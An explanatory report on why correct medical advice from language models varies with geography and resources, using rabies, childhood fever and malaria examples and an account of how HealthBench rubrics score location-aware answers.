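# How Resources and Geography Change Correct Medical Advice from Language Models

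## Why the right medical advice depends on where the patient is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions from people in every kind of health system, and the right answer to many of those questions depends on where the person is. Suppose someone writes that a dog has just bitten their leg and broken the skin, and asks whether they need treatment for rabies. If the bite happened in England, they don't, and should clean the wound and watch for ordinary infection. If it happened in India, they need treatment that day. They should wash the wound with soap and running water for 15 minutes, then go to a clinic for rabies vaccine and rabies immunoglobulin, a dose of ready-made antibodies that a doctor injects into the wound. The English advice could kill a patient in India, because rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, while the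 Indian advice would put a patient in England through a course of unnecessary injections.

The two countries' health authorities give different advice because the risk of rabies from dogs differs, not because they disagree about the medicine. English clinicians consult *Rabies*, a summary table from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) that begins with the country and the animal. A bite that leaves saliva in the wound calls for no rabies treatment if it happened in a no-risk country, but an unvaccinated person bitten in a high-risk country needs immunoglobulin and four doses of vaccine over three weeks. British animals other than bats have been free of rabies since 1902, according to UKHSA's *How to avoid rabies and what to do if you're exposed* (2025). In India the virus spreads continually among dogs, and the National Centre for Disease Control's *Training Module on Rabies for Medical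 Officers* tells doctors to suspect rabies in every animal bite. For bats, the UK advice is the more cautious. Some British bats carry rabies-like viruses, so a bat bite in the UK calls for prompt contact with a doctor, while under the Indian module it does not ordinarily call for vaccine.

### What changes from place to place

The resource setting is the drugs, tests, staff, money and transport available where a patient gets care. It can vary as much within a country as between countries. Krishna, Thangaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Availability of anti-rabies vaccine and rabies immunoglobulin in Indian health facilities*, sent survey teams to check stock at 534 facilities in 60 Indian districts. Of the 467 public facilities, 79.7% had at least one vial of vaccine on the day of the visit, but only 20.3% had immunoglobulin. Immunoglobulin was in stock at 69.2% of the medical college hospitals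 and 5.9% of the primary care facilities.

A patient at a village clinic usually cannot get the full rabies treatment that the national recommendation calls for. Better advice for that patient would be to start the vaccine at the clinic and then travel to a hospital for the immunoglobulin, which doctors can still give up to the seventh day after the first vaccine dose. Availability can change the advice in a rich country too. When requests for rabies treatment surged in England in June 2025, UKHSA's *Interim recommendations for human rabies immunoglobulin (HRIG) use* (2025) kept the full weight-based dose for children bitten in high-risk countries, people with severely weakened immune systems and anyone exposed to a confirmed rabid animal. It recommended a single vial for most other adults with a serious bite.

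The right advice depends on the available equipment and staff as well as the available drugs. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's *International Guidelines for the Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock in Children* (2026) suggest rapid infusions of up to 40–60 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first hour for a child in septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection. This suggestion applies to health systems with intensive care, and the guidelines make a separate recommendation for systems without it.

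Access to care is the second factor that changes the right advice. Patients may be unable to reach a drug stocked 80 kilometres away or return for a follow-up appointment. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025), which argues for medical AI that adapts to its surroundings, gives the example of recommending a hospital stay over outpatient treatment in a region where patients struggle to return for follow-up. Rabies vaccination depends on patients being able to return, since it takes several visits over weeks. Krishna and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the Indian public facilities offering the vaccine followed up with patients who missed a dose.

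The third reason is cost. The National Centre for Disease Control's *National Guidelines on Rabies Prophylaxis* (2015) explain that the price of injecting modern vaccines into muscle had limited their use, so in 2006 India's drug regulator approved injection into the skin, which allows the same supply to treat more patients. The guidelines also describe human immunoglobulin as expensive and imported. Most Indian public facilities that stock immunoglobulin use an Indian-made version derived from horse serum. India's public clinics mostly give rabies treatment free. Elsewhere, whether a patient gets treated can depend on the cost. The Indian training module puts the average at US$40 in Africa and US$49 in Asia, and describes it as a potentially catastrophic burden for a family.

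The fourth is local epidemiology, meaning which diseases are common in a place and which drugs they resist. The dogs of England and India are one example. Another is an antibiotic that clears an infection in one region but fails in the next because the bacteria there have become resistant. All four influences matter most in low- and middle-income countries, those below the World Bank's threshold for high income. A health worker treating a feverish child in a malarial district can face all four at once.

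### Differences that come from law or custom

Medical advice also varies between places because experts set different thresholds for treatment, regardless of local supplies or germs. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. US guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for every adult aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. Under UK guidance, doctors first calculate the patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and routinely offer the drug if the risk is 10% or higher. A 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a risk of 4.5% would get a prescription in the US but not in the UK, although statins are available in both countries.

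A clinical practice guideline, a set of recommendations that a health authority or medical society publishes for managing a condition, therefore reflects both what a place can do and needs to do and what its institutions have settled on. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives osteoporosis as an example. Although the research literature is the same for both, American guidelines estimate fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while those of the German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty more.

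Both kinds of difference can appear in the same evaluation. Bui and colleagues describe one by Dey and colleagues (2025), which used HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, to score a chatbot that gave Indian women information on reproductive health. One answer lost credit because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in US markets. Another, on breastfeeding, lost credit for leaving out US federal law. The fish list is a matter of resources because it concerns what a woman can buy, while the breastfeeding example is purely legal. This report is about the first kind of difference, though any test built on national guidelines will also pick up some of the second.

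Not everyone accepts that medical answers should vary. Most multilingual medical tests are translations that keep the original answer key, so a different answer in Hindi counts as an error. This is clearly right for some facts, such as how a drug works, which are the same in every language. Bui and colleagues asked medical professionals in three countries whether the language of a question should influence the answer. In Germany, 65% said it should not, while in the United States, 57% preferred answers that reflect the medical approaches of the language's culture. But these options were about culture, so a doctor could oppose adapting answers to culture and still want the advice for a village clinic to differ from the advice for a teaching hospital.

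### How a language model learns to give advice

Location can affect a model's medical advice at each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* that the model also learns grammar and a great deal of factual knowledge this way. What it learns depends partly on how much of the text comes from each source. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions.

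A pretrained model continues text; it does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of requests paired with good responses until it responds in the same manner. Then comes training on a reward, a score that the process pushes the model to increase. The model writes several answers to one question, each answer gets a score, and the training adjusts the model so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. In one common method the quantity that matters is an answer's score relative to its group:

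advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

An answer scoring 0.8 in a group that averages 0.5 gets a push upward, and one scoring 0.3 gets a push down.

A program can score a mathematics answer by comparing the final result with the known one, and it can score software by running the code against tests. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med* that open-ended medical questions have no such easy check. Two good answers may share almost no wording, and another may be sensible except for one dangerous sentence. Scoring these answers therefore requires judgment. Developers can ask people which of two answers they prefer. They can train a reward model on many such judgments to predict how good people would find a new answer. Or they can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question, and have a person or another model decide whether an answer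 meets each criterion.

Zhu and colleagues compared simple yes-or-no criteria with a version that gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and averages the results. Under yes-or-no scoring, an answer to the dog-bite question that never mentions rabies vaccine scores the same on that criterion as one that calls the vaccine unnecessary. Under the three-way version the second answer loses a point, as an Indian doctor would want. In England "unnecessary" is correct, so the same answer gains or loses a point depending on which place the rubric's writer had in mind.

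Language models often write the rubrics, because physicians' time is expensive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) assembled about 20,000 medical prompts, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a rubric for each, and used a smaller OpenAI model as the grader. Zhu and colleagues had three models from different companies propose criteria independently and kept only those that all three supported. Training a small open model on the resulting rewards, with their other refinements, raised its score on the hard portion of HealthBench from 6.3 to 39. Such rewards can change how a model answers, so it matters whose circumstances the criteria describe.

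One way around the problem is to grade against a published guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, and their automated grader gave the same rating as physicians on 178 of 200 test cases. This makes grading far cheaper, but choosing the edition still requires judgment. Under the US text, for example, withholding a statin from the 46-year-old woman is a mistake.

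### Knowledge, stated location and default

When a model gives a patient in India advice about a dog bite that is meant for England, there are several possible causes, which need different fixes. The model may lack the knowledge, in which case it would also fail if asked directly what Indian guidelines recommend. It may have the knowledge but not use it, so that a patient who mentions being in Pune still gets the answer for England. Or the patient may not have said where they are, so the model assumed a default setting. Better sources would help with the first problem but not the third.

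Experiments do not always separate a model's use of the stated location from its knowledge of local guidance. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of cases on points where the US and International editions of *BMJ Best Practice* differ, and told seven versions of Google's Gemini which region applied. The models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the US cases. When the prompt included the correct edition, the average International score rose by 18.9 points to 77.0%, and the gap shrank to 5.4 points. Much of the original gap therefore looks like missing or unreliable knowledge. The remainder is harder to explain that way, since the models had the right text and still failed on almost a quarter of the International cases.

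Some answers also seemed local because they used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but applied thresholds more typical of American practice. The International editions rely largely on British, European and other global guidelines, so the 11-point gap mostly reflects differences between wealthy health systems. It doesn't measure how well the same models would do for a rural clinic.

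Evidence from poorer settings supports the same conclusion, at least for epilepsy. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models local clinicians' notes from a setting with few specialists and asked the models to predict which anti-seizure drugs the physicians prescribed. Neurologists who read the models' reasoning traced the errors to Western prescribing defaults, even though the notes recorded local care.

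When no location is given, a model's advice may depend on the language of the question. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's emergency recommendations changed with the language, although the model applied American norms when the prompt placed the patient in the United States. The experiment covered one model and had no clinicians' answers for comparison, so it shows that the advice differed but not which version was right. Language is also a poor guide to location. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires, or a community health worker (a local person with short training who gives basic care) in rural Oaxaca. A model could ask where the patient is, but the answer "India" would not show whether the nearest clinic stocks immunoglobulin, which may be more useful to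 know for a bad dog bite.

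## A child with fever in different settings

A three-year-old girl has had a fever for two days, and her mother can find no rash, cough or other obvious cause. It could be a virus that will pass by itself, but it could also be malaria, pneumonia, meningitis or a blood infection, any of which can kill a small child within days. The right next step depends a good deal on where she is. In a well-equipped city hospital, she may not need a malaria test. At a district clinic in a malarial area, that test is one of the first steps. In a village eight hours from a hospital, the hard decision is whether to make the trip.

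### The city hospital

If the hospital is in London, its doctors work from *Fever in under 5s* (2019), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for England. They check the girl's breathing, circulation and consciousness, then look for her signs in a traffic-light table. A child who responds normally, stays awake and has a moist mouth is green. A heart rate above 140 beats per minute would make her amber. Red signs include a stiff neck, grunting, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, and failing to stay awake after being roused. NICE's *April 2025 exceptional surveillance of fever in under 5s* (2025) left this table unchanged.

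If she has only green signs, the doctors test her urine, check for pneumonia and send her home with advice about fluids and warning signs. If she has a red sign, they test her blood and urine and consider a lumbar puncture, which draws fluid from around the spinal cord to look for meningitis. If she is in shock or they can't rouse her, they inject an antibiotic such as ceftriaxone immediately and consider intensive care. They ask about recent travel to find out whether she could have malaria.

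The same hospital, with the same equipment, could instead be in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. In its malaria guidelines, written for countries to adapt, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) advises doctors in malarial areas to suspect the disease in anyone with a fever and no other obvious cause, and to confirm it with a test that gives a result within two hours. If the girl has severe malaria, WHO (2025) recommends injections of artesunate, a fast-acting malaria drug, for at least 24 hours and until she can swallow medicine, followed by three days of tablets. The two hospitals can provide the same care, but they start differently because malaria is common in Uganda and almost absent from London.

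### The district clinic

The district clinic, in the Ugandan countryside, has a nurse, rapid malaria tests and a cupboard of tablets, but no laboratory. *Assess and Classify sick child age 2 months up to 5 Years* (2019), a chart for clinics like this one, starts with danger signs, such as convulsions, vomiting everything, being unable to drink, or unusual sleepiness. If the nurse finds one of these, or a stiff neck, she gives the girl first doses of a malaria drug and an antibiotic without waiting to work out the cause. She also treats the girl to prevent low blood sugar and sends her urgently to hospital.

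If the girl has no danger sign, the nurse pricks her finger and runs a rapid malaria test. The test needs no electricity, and a health worker can learn to use it in a day. If the test is positive, the girl gets three days of tablets that combine an artemisinin drug with a second, longer-acting one. WHO (2025) lists six such combinations. If the test is negative, the nurse looks for another cause of the fever.

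How far should she trust the result? Most of these tests detect HRP2, a protein made by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the most dangerous malaria parasite. WHO puts their average sensitivity, the share of infected patients who test positive, at 95.0%. Their average specificity, the share of uninfected patients who test negative, is 95.2%. It would be natural to conclude that a positive result is about 95% likely to be right, but that is a mistake. The answer also depends on how common malaria is among the children who take the test, and Bayes' rule gives the relation:

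chance of malaria after a positive test = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and 40% of the feverish children at this clinic have malaria. Of 1,000 children, 400 have malaria, and the test detects 380 of them. It also gives a false positive for 30 of the 600 who don't have it. So 380 of the 410 positive results are correct, about 93%. Of the 590 children who test negative, 20 have malaria, about 3%. The nurse can reasonably treat for malaria after a positive result and look for another cause of the fever after a negative one.

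Where only 0.1% of feverish children have malaria, a positive result from the same test means only about a 2% chance of malaria. Of 100,000 such children, 100 have malaria and the test finds 95 of them, but 4,995 children without malaria also test positive. Someone who trusts a positive result there will treat many children for the wrong disease and may stop looking for the right one. In places with very little malaria, WHO advises health workers to ask about exposure, such as recent travel, before testing. WHO's stated reason is that testing every fever there is expensive and finds few cases. Asking first also makes a positive result more reliable, because malaria is more common among children who have been exposed. If the girl in London came back from Uganda last week, the 0.1% figure no longer applies to her.

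The 93% is the chance that the girl carries the parasite, not the chance that it is causing her fever. Where malaria is common, many people carry a few parasites without being ill from them. HRP2 also stays in the blood for one to five weeks after successful treatment, so a child who had malaria last month can test positive while ill with something else.

The test can also miss infections. Some parasites have lost the gene for HRP2, and in countries in the Horn of Africa, tests that rely on it have missed up to 80% of cases, according to WHO (2026), which approved three new tests in April to address this. In that worst case, the test's sensitivity is only 20%. If 400 of 1,000 children are infected, it misses 320 of them, and 570 uninfected children also test negative. The chance of malaria after a negative result is then 36% instead of 3%. If a nurse working where the test performs this badly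 sent every child who tested negative home without treatment, as is good practice elsewhere, some of the children would die.

When the clinic has no tests left, under the 2019 chart the nurse treats the girl for malaria if the local risk is high, or if the risk is low and the nurse finds no other obvious cause. At 40% prevalence, 600 of every 1,000 children treated this way don't need the malaria drug, but treating them all is still better than leaving the other 400 untreated.

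### Which malaria drug still works

The right tablets for a child who tests positive for malaria depend on the country, because each country chooses its own first-line combination. WHO recommends replacing a drug once treatment fails in 10% or more of patients in monitoring studies. The replacement should cure more than 95% of patients on average.

allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (August 2026) reports on a nationwide genetic survey that found widespread resistance markers, including mutations linked to partial artemisinin resistance. These mutations raise concern about how long Ethiopia's first-line drug combination, artemether-lumefantrine, will stay effective. GMJ News' *Artemisinin Resistance Surges in East Africa, Threatening Malaria Treatment Efficacy* (2026) covers an Imperial College London study that mapped the spread of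 the same kind of resistance across East Africa. Resistance markers don't prove that treatment is failing. With partial resistance, artemisinin clears parasites more slowly and leaves more for the partner drug to clear, but patients can still recover as long as the partner drug works.

The November 2024 edition of the WHO guidelines still contained an outdated passage that reported artemisinin resistance in five countries of South-East Asia and no evidence of it elsewhere. Anyone who relied on that passage would be wrong about Uganda and Ethiopia. The error would also matter for hospital care, because where resistance is established, WHO recommends treating severe malaria with full doses of both artesunate and quinine, an older drug.

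The guidelines also change often. MESA's *WHO guidelines for malaria (September 2026)* (2026) dates the current edition to 10 September 2026, and WHO lists ten versions that this edition replaces, the oldest from February 2021. The updates listed for the new edition don't concern rapid tests, referral or severe malaria.

### The village

In the village, the mother turns to a community health worker. *Effectiveness of rectal artesunate as pre-referral treatment for severe malaria in children* describes the usual division of work. Community health workers can give tablets for uncomplicated malaria but aren't trained to treat the severe form. Small health centres often lack the equipment or permission to inject malaria drugs, and usually only larger hospitals have wards that can manage a severely ill child. *Treatment-Seeking for Children with Suspected Severe Malaria* explains that in Nigeria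 those hospitals are few and hard to reach, and that the rural population is poor and has little transport. *Safety, tolerability and pharmacokinetic properties of intranasal artesunate* (2026) cites surveys in which 40% of feverish children never came to a clinic or hospital.

"Take her to hospital" is therefore expensive advice, and whether it's good advice depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the girl has a serious illness that needs a hospital. Let B be the benefit of referral, meaning how much going there lowers her risk of death if she does have one. Let C be the cost and risk of the trip. The family pays C whether or not she turns out to be seriously ill, while the benefit comes only if she is. On average, then, she gains from going if

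p × B > C

or, dividing by B, if p is higher than C/B. To compare the two sides, C has to be in the same units as B. The fare, the lost work, the other children left at home and the road at night all have to become an equivalent risk of death. Nobody can measure that exactly, and a mother may reasonably weigh it differently from a doctor.

The numbers in this table are invented. B and C are in percentage points of risk of death.

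| The girl's condition | p | p × B, hospital 30 minutes away (B = 50, C = 1) | p × B, hospital eight hours away (B = 30, C = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish, but drinking and playing | 1% | 0.5: stay | 0.3: stay |
| Listless and drinking less than usual | 5% | 2.5: go | 1.5: stay, and check again soon |
| Will not wake | 50% | 25: go | 15: go |

Distance raises the threshold from 2% to 10%. A longer trip costs more, and it helps less because some children get worse or die on the way. Only the advice for the listless child changes. If the girl won't wake, she should go to hospital from either place. A community health worker can reach much the same answer from a list of danger signs without any arithmetic, since each sign marks a child whose p is high enough to justify almost any journey.

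NICE's guideline reflects a place where C is small. It recommends that a child with a red sign but no immediately life-threatening illness see a clinician face to face within two hours, but nobody in the village could follow that advice.

### A dose before the journey

For a child who has to travel eight hours, the delay is the main danger. Without treatment, severe malaria kills nearly every patient, and with prompt treatment and good care it still kills 10–20%, according to *Rectal artesunate for pre-referral treatment of severe malaria* (2017). The risk of death is greatest in the first 24 hours. WHO therefore recommends a first dose of a malaria drug before any journey of six hours or more. The first choice is an injection of artesunate. If nobody can give the injection, a child under six can have an artesunate suppository, which a community health worker can insert even if the child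 is vomiting or unconscious.

In terms of the rule, the dose restores some of the benefit lost to the journey. If it raises B from 30 points to 40, again with invented numbers, the chance of survival for the girl who won't wake rises by another 5 points. *Caring for Sick Child in the Community* (2014), a WHO and UNICEF training manual, specifies two 100 mg suppositories for a child her age. If she had a different danger sign and could still drink, she would get a first dose of artemether-lumefantrine tablets, and the health facility would work out later whether she had malaria. That would be bad practice in a clinic. For ordinary suspected malaria, WHO calls it unsafe to give only the first dose of a course while waiting for a diagnosis, and warns that this could lead to drug resistance.

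The evidence for the suppositories is mixed. In the one large randomized trial, with 17,826 children and adults in Bangladesh, Ghana and Tanzania, they cut deaths among children under six by about a quarter compared with a placebo. Among older children and adults, more people died with the drug than without it. The WHO guideline group could find no plausible explanation for the extra deaths and thought they might be due to chance, but it limited its recommendation to children under six. *Community access to rectal artesunate for malaria (CARAMAL)* notes that the protective effect also varied with the study site and the length of the referral.

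The CARAMAL project then followed children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria and Uganda as their health services introduced the suppositories. Death rates among severely ill children did not fall in any of the three countries, and in Nigeria the rate rose from 4.2% to 16.1%. Fewer than 10% of the children completed the full treatment of injections and tablets. In response, WHO asked countries that had not yet introduced the suppositories to wait, in *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2022).

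Researchers dispute whether the suppositories failed. *The CARAMAL study could not assess the effectiveness of rectal artesunate* argues that comparing death rates before and after a change can't separate the drug's effect from everything else that changed, including which children entered the study. It also stresses that the drug reduces the number of parasites about 10,000-fold within 48 hours. *Pre-referral rectal artesunate is no “magic bullet” in weak health systems* replies, in effect, that a child is likely to die or suffer lasting harm unless every later step also works.

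WHO commissioned an expert review, which led to WHO's *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2023). Olumese (2023), in *WHO Update on Rectal Artesunate for Pre-referral Treatment in Children*, reported the review's finding that biases in the study's design made the effects on deaths and referral hard to interpret. He also cited a Zambian programme in which the death rate fell from 3.1% to 0.1% in two districts and from 10.7% to 1.4% in others. This is another before-and-after comparison and has the same weakness. The randomized trial is still the best evidence that the dose saves young children, and its participants were assured of referral and good care afterwards.

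For the mother in the village, "give the suppository" is incomplete and possibly harmful advice. In CARAMAL, children who received the suppository were less likely to complete their referral, possibly because families saw less reason to pay for the trip once the child looked better. Giving artesunate without following it with combination tablets can also let resistant parasites spread. If the family cannot travel, WHO's fallback, based on expert opinion, is to continue the suppositories until the girl can swallow and then give a full course of tablets.

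National policy can change the age limit. Uganda's policy, as presented by Nabakooza in *The Updated Malaria Policy, Strategy & case management guidelines*, provides the suppositories for children under five at community level and in the smallest health centres. A five-year-old would qualify under the WHO recommendation but not under Uganda's policy.

### Stock, storage and price

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the drugs are in stock. Governments try to ensure this with an essential medicines list, which names the drugs that the health system should always have and often the level of facility that should hold each one. WHO publishes a model list, and countries draw up their own. In her foreword to the Uganda Ministry of Health's *Uganda Clinical Guidelines 2023* (2023), the health minister describes the guidelines as a basis for procurement and supply as well as for treatment,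 with the aim of getting the most health from limited resources. Even a good treatment may be hard to find in a public clinic if it is missing from such a list.

Clinics can run out of drugs on the list, which is called a stock-out. The Indian survey of rabies immunoglobulin is one measure of how far a clinic's supply can fall short of a national recommendation. Drugs that are in stock may also not work properly. According to WHO, artemisinin drugs are chemically unstable, and tropical heat makes this worse. Shops often keep malaria drugs in hot, humid conditions and sell them after they expire. Some tablets are fakes with little or no active ingredient. If the girl's fever doesn't go down after treatment, poor-quality tablets are one possible explanation, and a doctor can easily mistake the treatment failure for drug resistance.

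Storage conditions can change which drug to recommend for bleeding after birth. The usual first choice is oxytocin, which makes the womb contract. It is injected and loses strength in the heat, so a clinic needs a working refrigerator and someone trained to give injections. Misoprostol is somewhat less effective and causes more shivering and fever, but it is a tablet that keeps at room temperature. Choosing misoprostol over oxytocin without a special reason would be worse care in the city hospital, but misoprostol is the better recommendation for a birth in the village with no refrigerator and no midwife.

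In severe malaria, the second-best drug can be the right choice when the best one is not at hand. *Single-step versus conventional injectable artesunate for severe malaria in children* summarizes a large trial in African children in which 230 of 2,712 (8.5%) died on artesunate and 297 of 2,713 (10.9%) died on quinine. Suppose a clinic has only quinine, and the nearest artesunate is in the next town. If nearly every untreated child dies, sending families to town saves more lives than giving quinine only if at least 97% of the children get artesunate in time. If only half of untreated children died, the threshold would still be 94%. This is consistent with WHO's advice on the dose before referral, which ranks artesunate first, then artemether where there is no artesunate, then quinine where there is neither.

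Price similarly affects how many people take a drug. The Indian training module gives an average cost of US$40 for rabies treatment in Africa, which would be 20 days' pay for someone earning an assumed $2 a day. Suppose one drug cures 95% of patients who finish it but costs ten days' wages, and half of patients finish. A second drug cures 85% of those who finish it and costs one day's wages, and 90% finish. If an unfinished course cures nobody, the first drug cures about 48 of every 100 patients and the second about 77.

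This reasoning fails if the cheap drug has stopped working, as chloroquine has against falciparum malaria in much of the world. It also leaves out the harm to other people if unfinished courses lead to drug resistance. And some people worry that calling the second-best treatment correct makes it easier to accept a lower standard of care for the poor.

### What a model has to know and ask

A language model advising the girl's mother or the nurse can know some of the facts it needs in advance, but only the person asking can supply the others. If it knows the country, and preferably the district, it can identify the national first-line drug, the level of resistance, whether the usual test misses local parasites, and roughly how common malaria is at that time of year. All of this can go out of date, as the passage on South-East Asia shows.

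Even when the country is named, the model needs to know how far away the hospital is, whether the family has a vehicle and money for the trip tonight, which tests and drugs are within reach, and whether anyone nearby can give an injection. It also needs the girl's age and weight, any recent travel, and whether she has had malaria treatment in the past few weeks. It should ask about danger signs first. If there is one, it should advise urgent care immediately and then ask about the journey and the drugs at hand, because a mother whose child is having a convulsion shouldn't have to answer six questions before she hears what to do.

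Much of the advice is the same in all three places. A child who has a convulsion, can't be woken or draws in her chest with each breath needs urgent care. A child who goes home should keep drinking, and someone should see her again if she gets worse. If she starts a course of malaria tablets, she should finish it. A negative malaria test is a reason to look for another cause of the fever.

Some of the remaining differences come from disagreements between guidelines. NICE recommends against cooling a feverish child with a damp sponge and allows ibuprofen for a child in distress, while the WHO malaria guidelines allow sponging if necessary and no longer recommend ibuprofen. A sponge and a bowl of water are available nearly everywhere, so a model that changes its advice on sponging between London and Kampala is following different guidelines rather than adapting to what the family has.

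## How HealthBench tests advice for different countries

To test whether a model fits its advice to the patient's surroundings, a benchmark needs an answer key that changes with the patient. Medical AI tests used to be mostly multiple-choice exams with the same answers for every patient, and models now score close to 100% on many of them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

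Most of the conversations are invented. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar Chinese test, describes them as largely written by language models. Others came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers, or started from search queries. Some users are patients and others are clinicians, and together they write in 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. The physicians wrote their criteria in English, with a median of 11 per conversation.

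### Seven themes and five axes

OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. The counts below come from *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025).

| Theme | Conversations | What a good response does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,098 | Fits the advice to local resources, norms and diseases |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,070 | Admits doubt where the case or the evidence is unclear |
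| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Uses the right language for a patient or a clinician |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices missing facts and asks for them |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognizes an emergency without raising false alarms |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles notes, test results and documents accurately |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

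Global health is HealthBench's largest theme, with about 22% of the conversations. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the theme as a test of adapting advice to health care settings around the world, especially where resources, norms and diseases differ. Because the theme covers norms as well as resources, a model could do well on it by knowing another country's conventions and still be of little use to a clinic that has run out of drugs.

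The five axes apply to individual criteria. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, lists 39% of criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy, 16% under context awareness, 8% under communication quality and 4% under instruction following. Context awareness seems the most relevant axis here. It covers whether a response takes account of the user's region, but also of their role and earlier messages, and whether it asks for missing information.

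One HealthBench conversation, in Brazilian Portuguese, is about sudden chest pain. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, describes some of the conversation's 25 criteria. A response earns 9 points for giving Brazil's emergency numbers (191, 192 or 193) and loses points for not suggesting that the user take aspirin. Advice to dial 911 would rightly miss the 9 points. But the score doesn't show whether a model that misses them lacks the Brazilian numbers or has assumed the wrong country.

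The right advice can also depend on what the user can afford. The 2025 study by Hisada and colleagues summarizes a conversation in which a user with psoriasis asks for help with their scalp. The assistant keeps recommending a visit to the doctor, and the user finally explains that they can't afford to go back to the clinic. One criterion checks whether the response distinguishes short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, from longer use under supervision. Repeating "see a doctor" no longer helps once the user has ruled out the clinic, and the criterion gives credit for advice about what they can safely do at home.

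### From criteria to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points are for things a response should do, and negative points are for mistakes. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the original version, receives the conversation, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets that criterion. It then does the same for the next one. The score for the conversation is

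score = points from all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

"Meeting" a negative criterion means making the mistake. Take the patient with a dog bite at an Indian village clinic, and suppose that the rubric has these four invented criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to start rabies vaccine today | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains where to go if the clinic has no immunoglobulin | +6 | No | 0 |
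| Tells the patient to wash the wound for 15 minutes | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Gives an emergency number that does not work in India | −7 | Yes | −7 |

The response earns 8 + 5 − 7 = 6 points out of a possible 19, the sum of the positive criteria, so its score is 6/19, or 0.32. The denominator excludes the −7, so a response that earns every positive point and makes no mistakes scores 1.

Without the wrong number, the same response would score 13/19, or 0.68, but it would still not tell the patient where to go for immunoglobulin. Points for general advice can make up for a gap in the local advice because HealthBench has no minimum that a response must reach. In Zheng and colleagues' Chinese test, each case has 30 criteria, and a response that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. This rule also counts every criterion equally, so a response could still meet ten with general advice.

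A real rubric shows how much one omission can lower a score. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a medical assistant, print four criteria for a clinician's question about a patient with hemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot normally. The patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and their blood pressure is falling. The response should tell the clinician to call for help in its first sentence or two (+10), mention fluids (+7) and give a specific dose of clotting factor (+8). A response loses 10 points if it doesn't direct the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant mentioned fluids but didn't say to call for help or give the dose, so on these four criteria it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −0.12. If it had also said to call for help, it would have gained 10 points and avoided the penalty, scoring 17/25, or 0.68.

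The conversation belongs to the emergency referrals theme, but the first criterion also depends on place. Its examples of help are 911, emergency department or intensive care staff, and hospital rapid-response teams. The wording allows for the setting, so a grader might accept "arrange transfer to the regional hospital" for a clinic that has none of these, but it might also read the list literally and reject the advice.

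Accounts differ on how HealthBench handles negative scores. Inspect Evals and the 2026 study by Hisada and colleagues average the conversation scores and then limit the average to between 0 and 1, while Ravichandran and colleagues limit each conversation's score before averaging. If a model scores 0.68 on one conversation and −0.12 on another, the first method gives 0.28. The second gives 0.34 because it raises the negative score to 0, so a dangerous response counts the same as a useless one.

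### HealthBench Consensus

OpenAI also released two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and replaces the detailed rubrics with 34 criteria that several physicians validated. Each criterion describes a general behavior and applies to many conversations. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a clinician's patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis has falling oxygen levels, and the criterion is whether the advice to get emergency help comes early and clearly. The full rubrics can be far more detailed, as with the dose of clotting factor.

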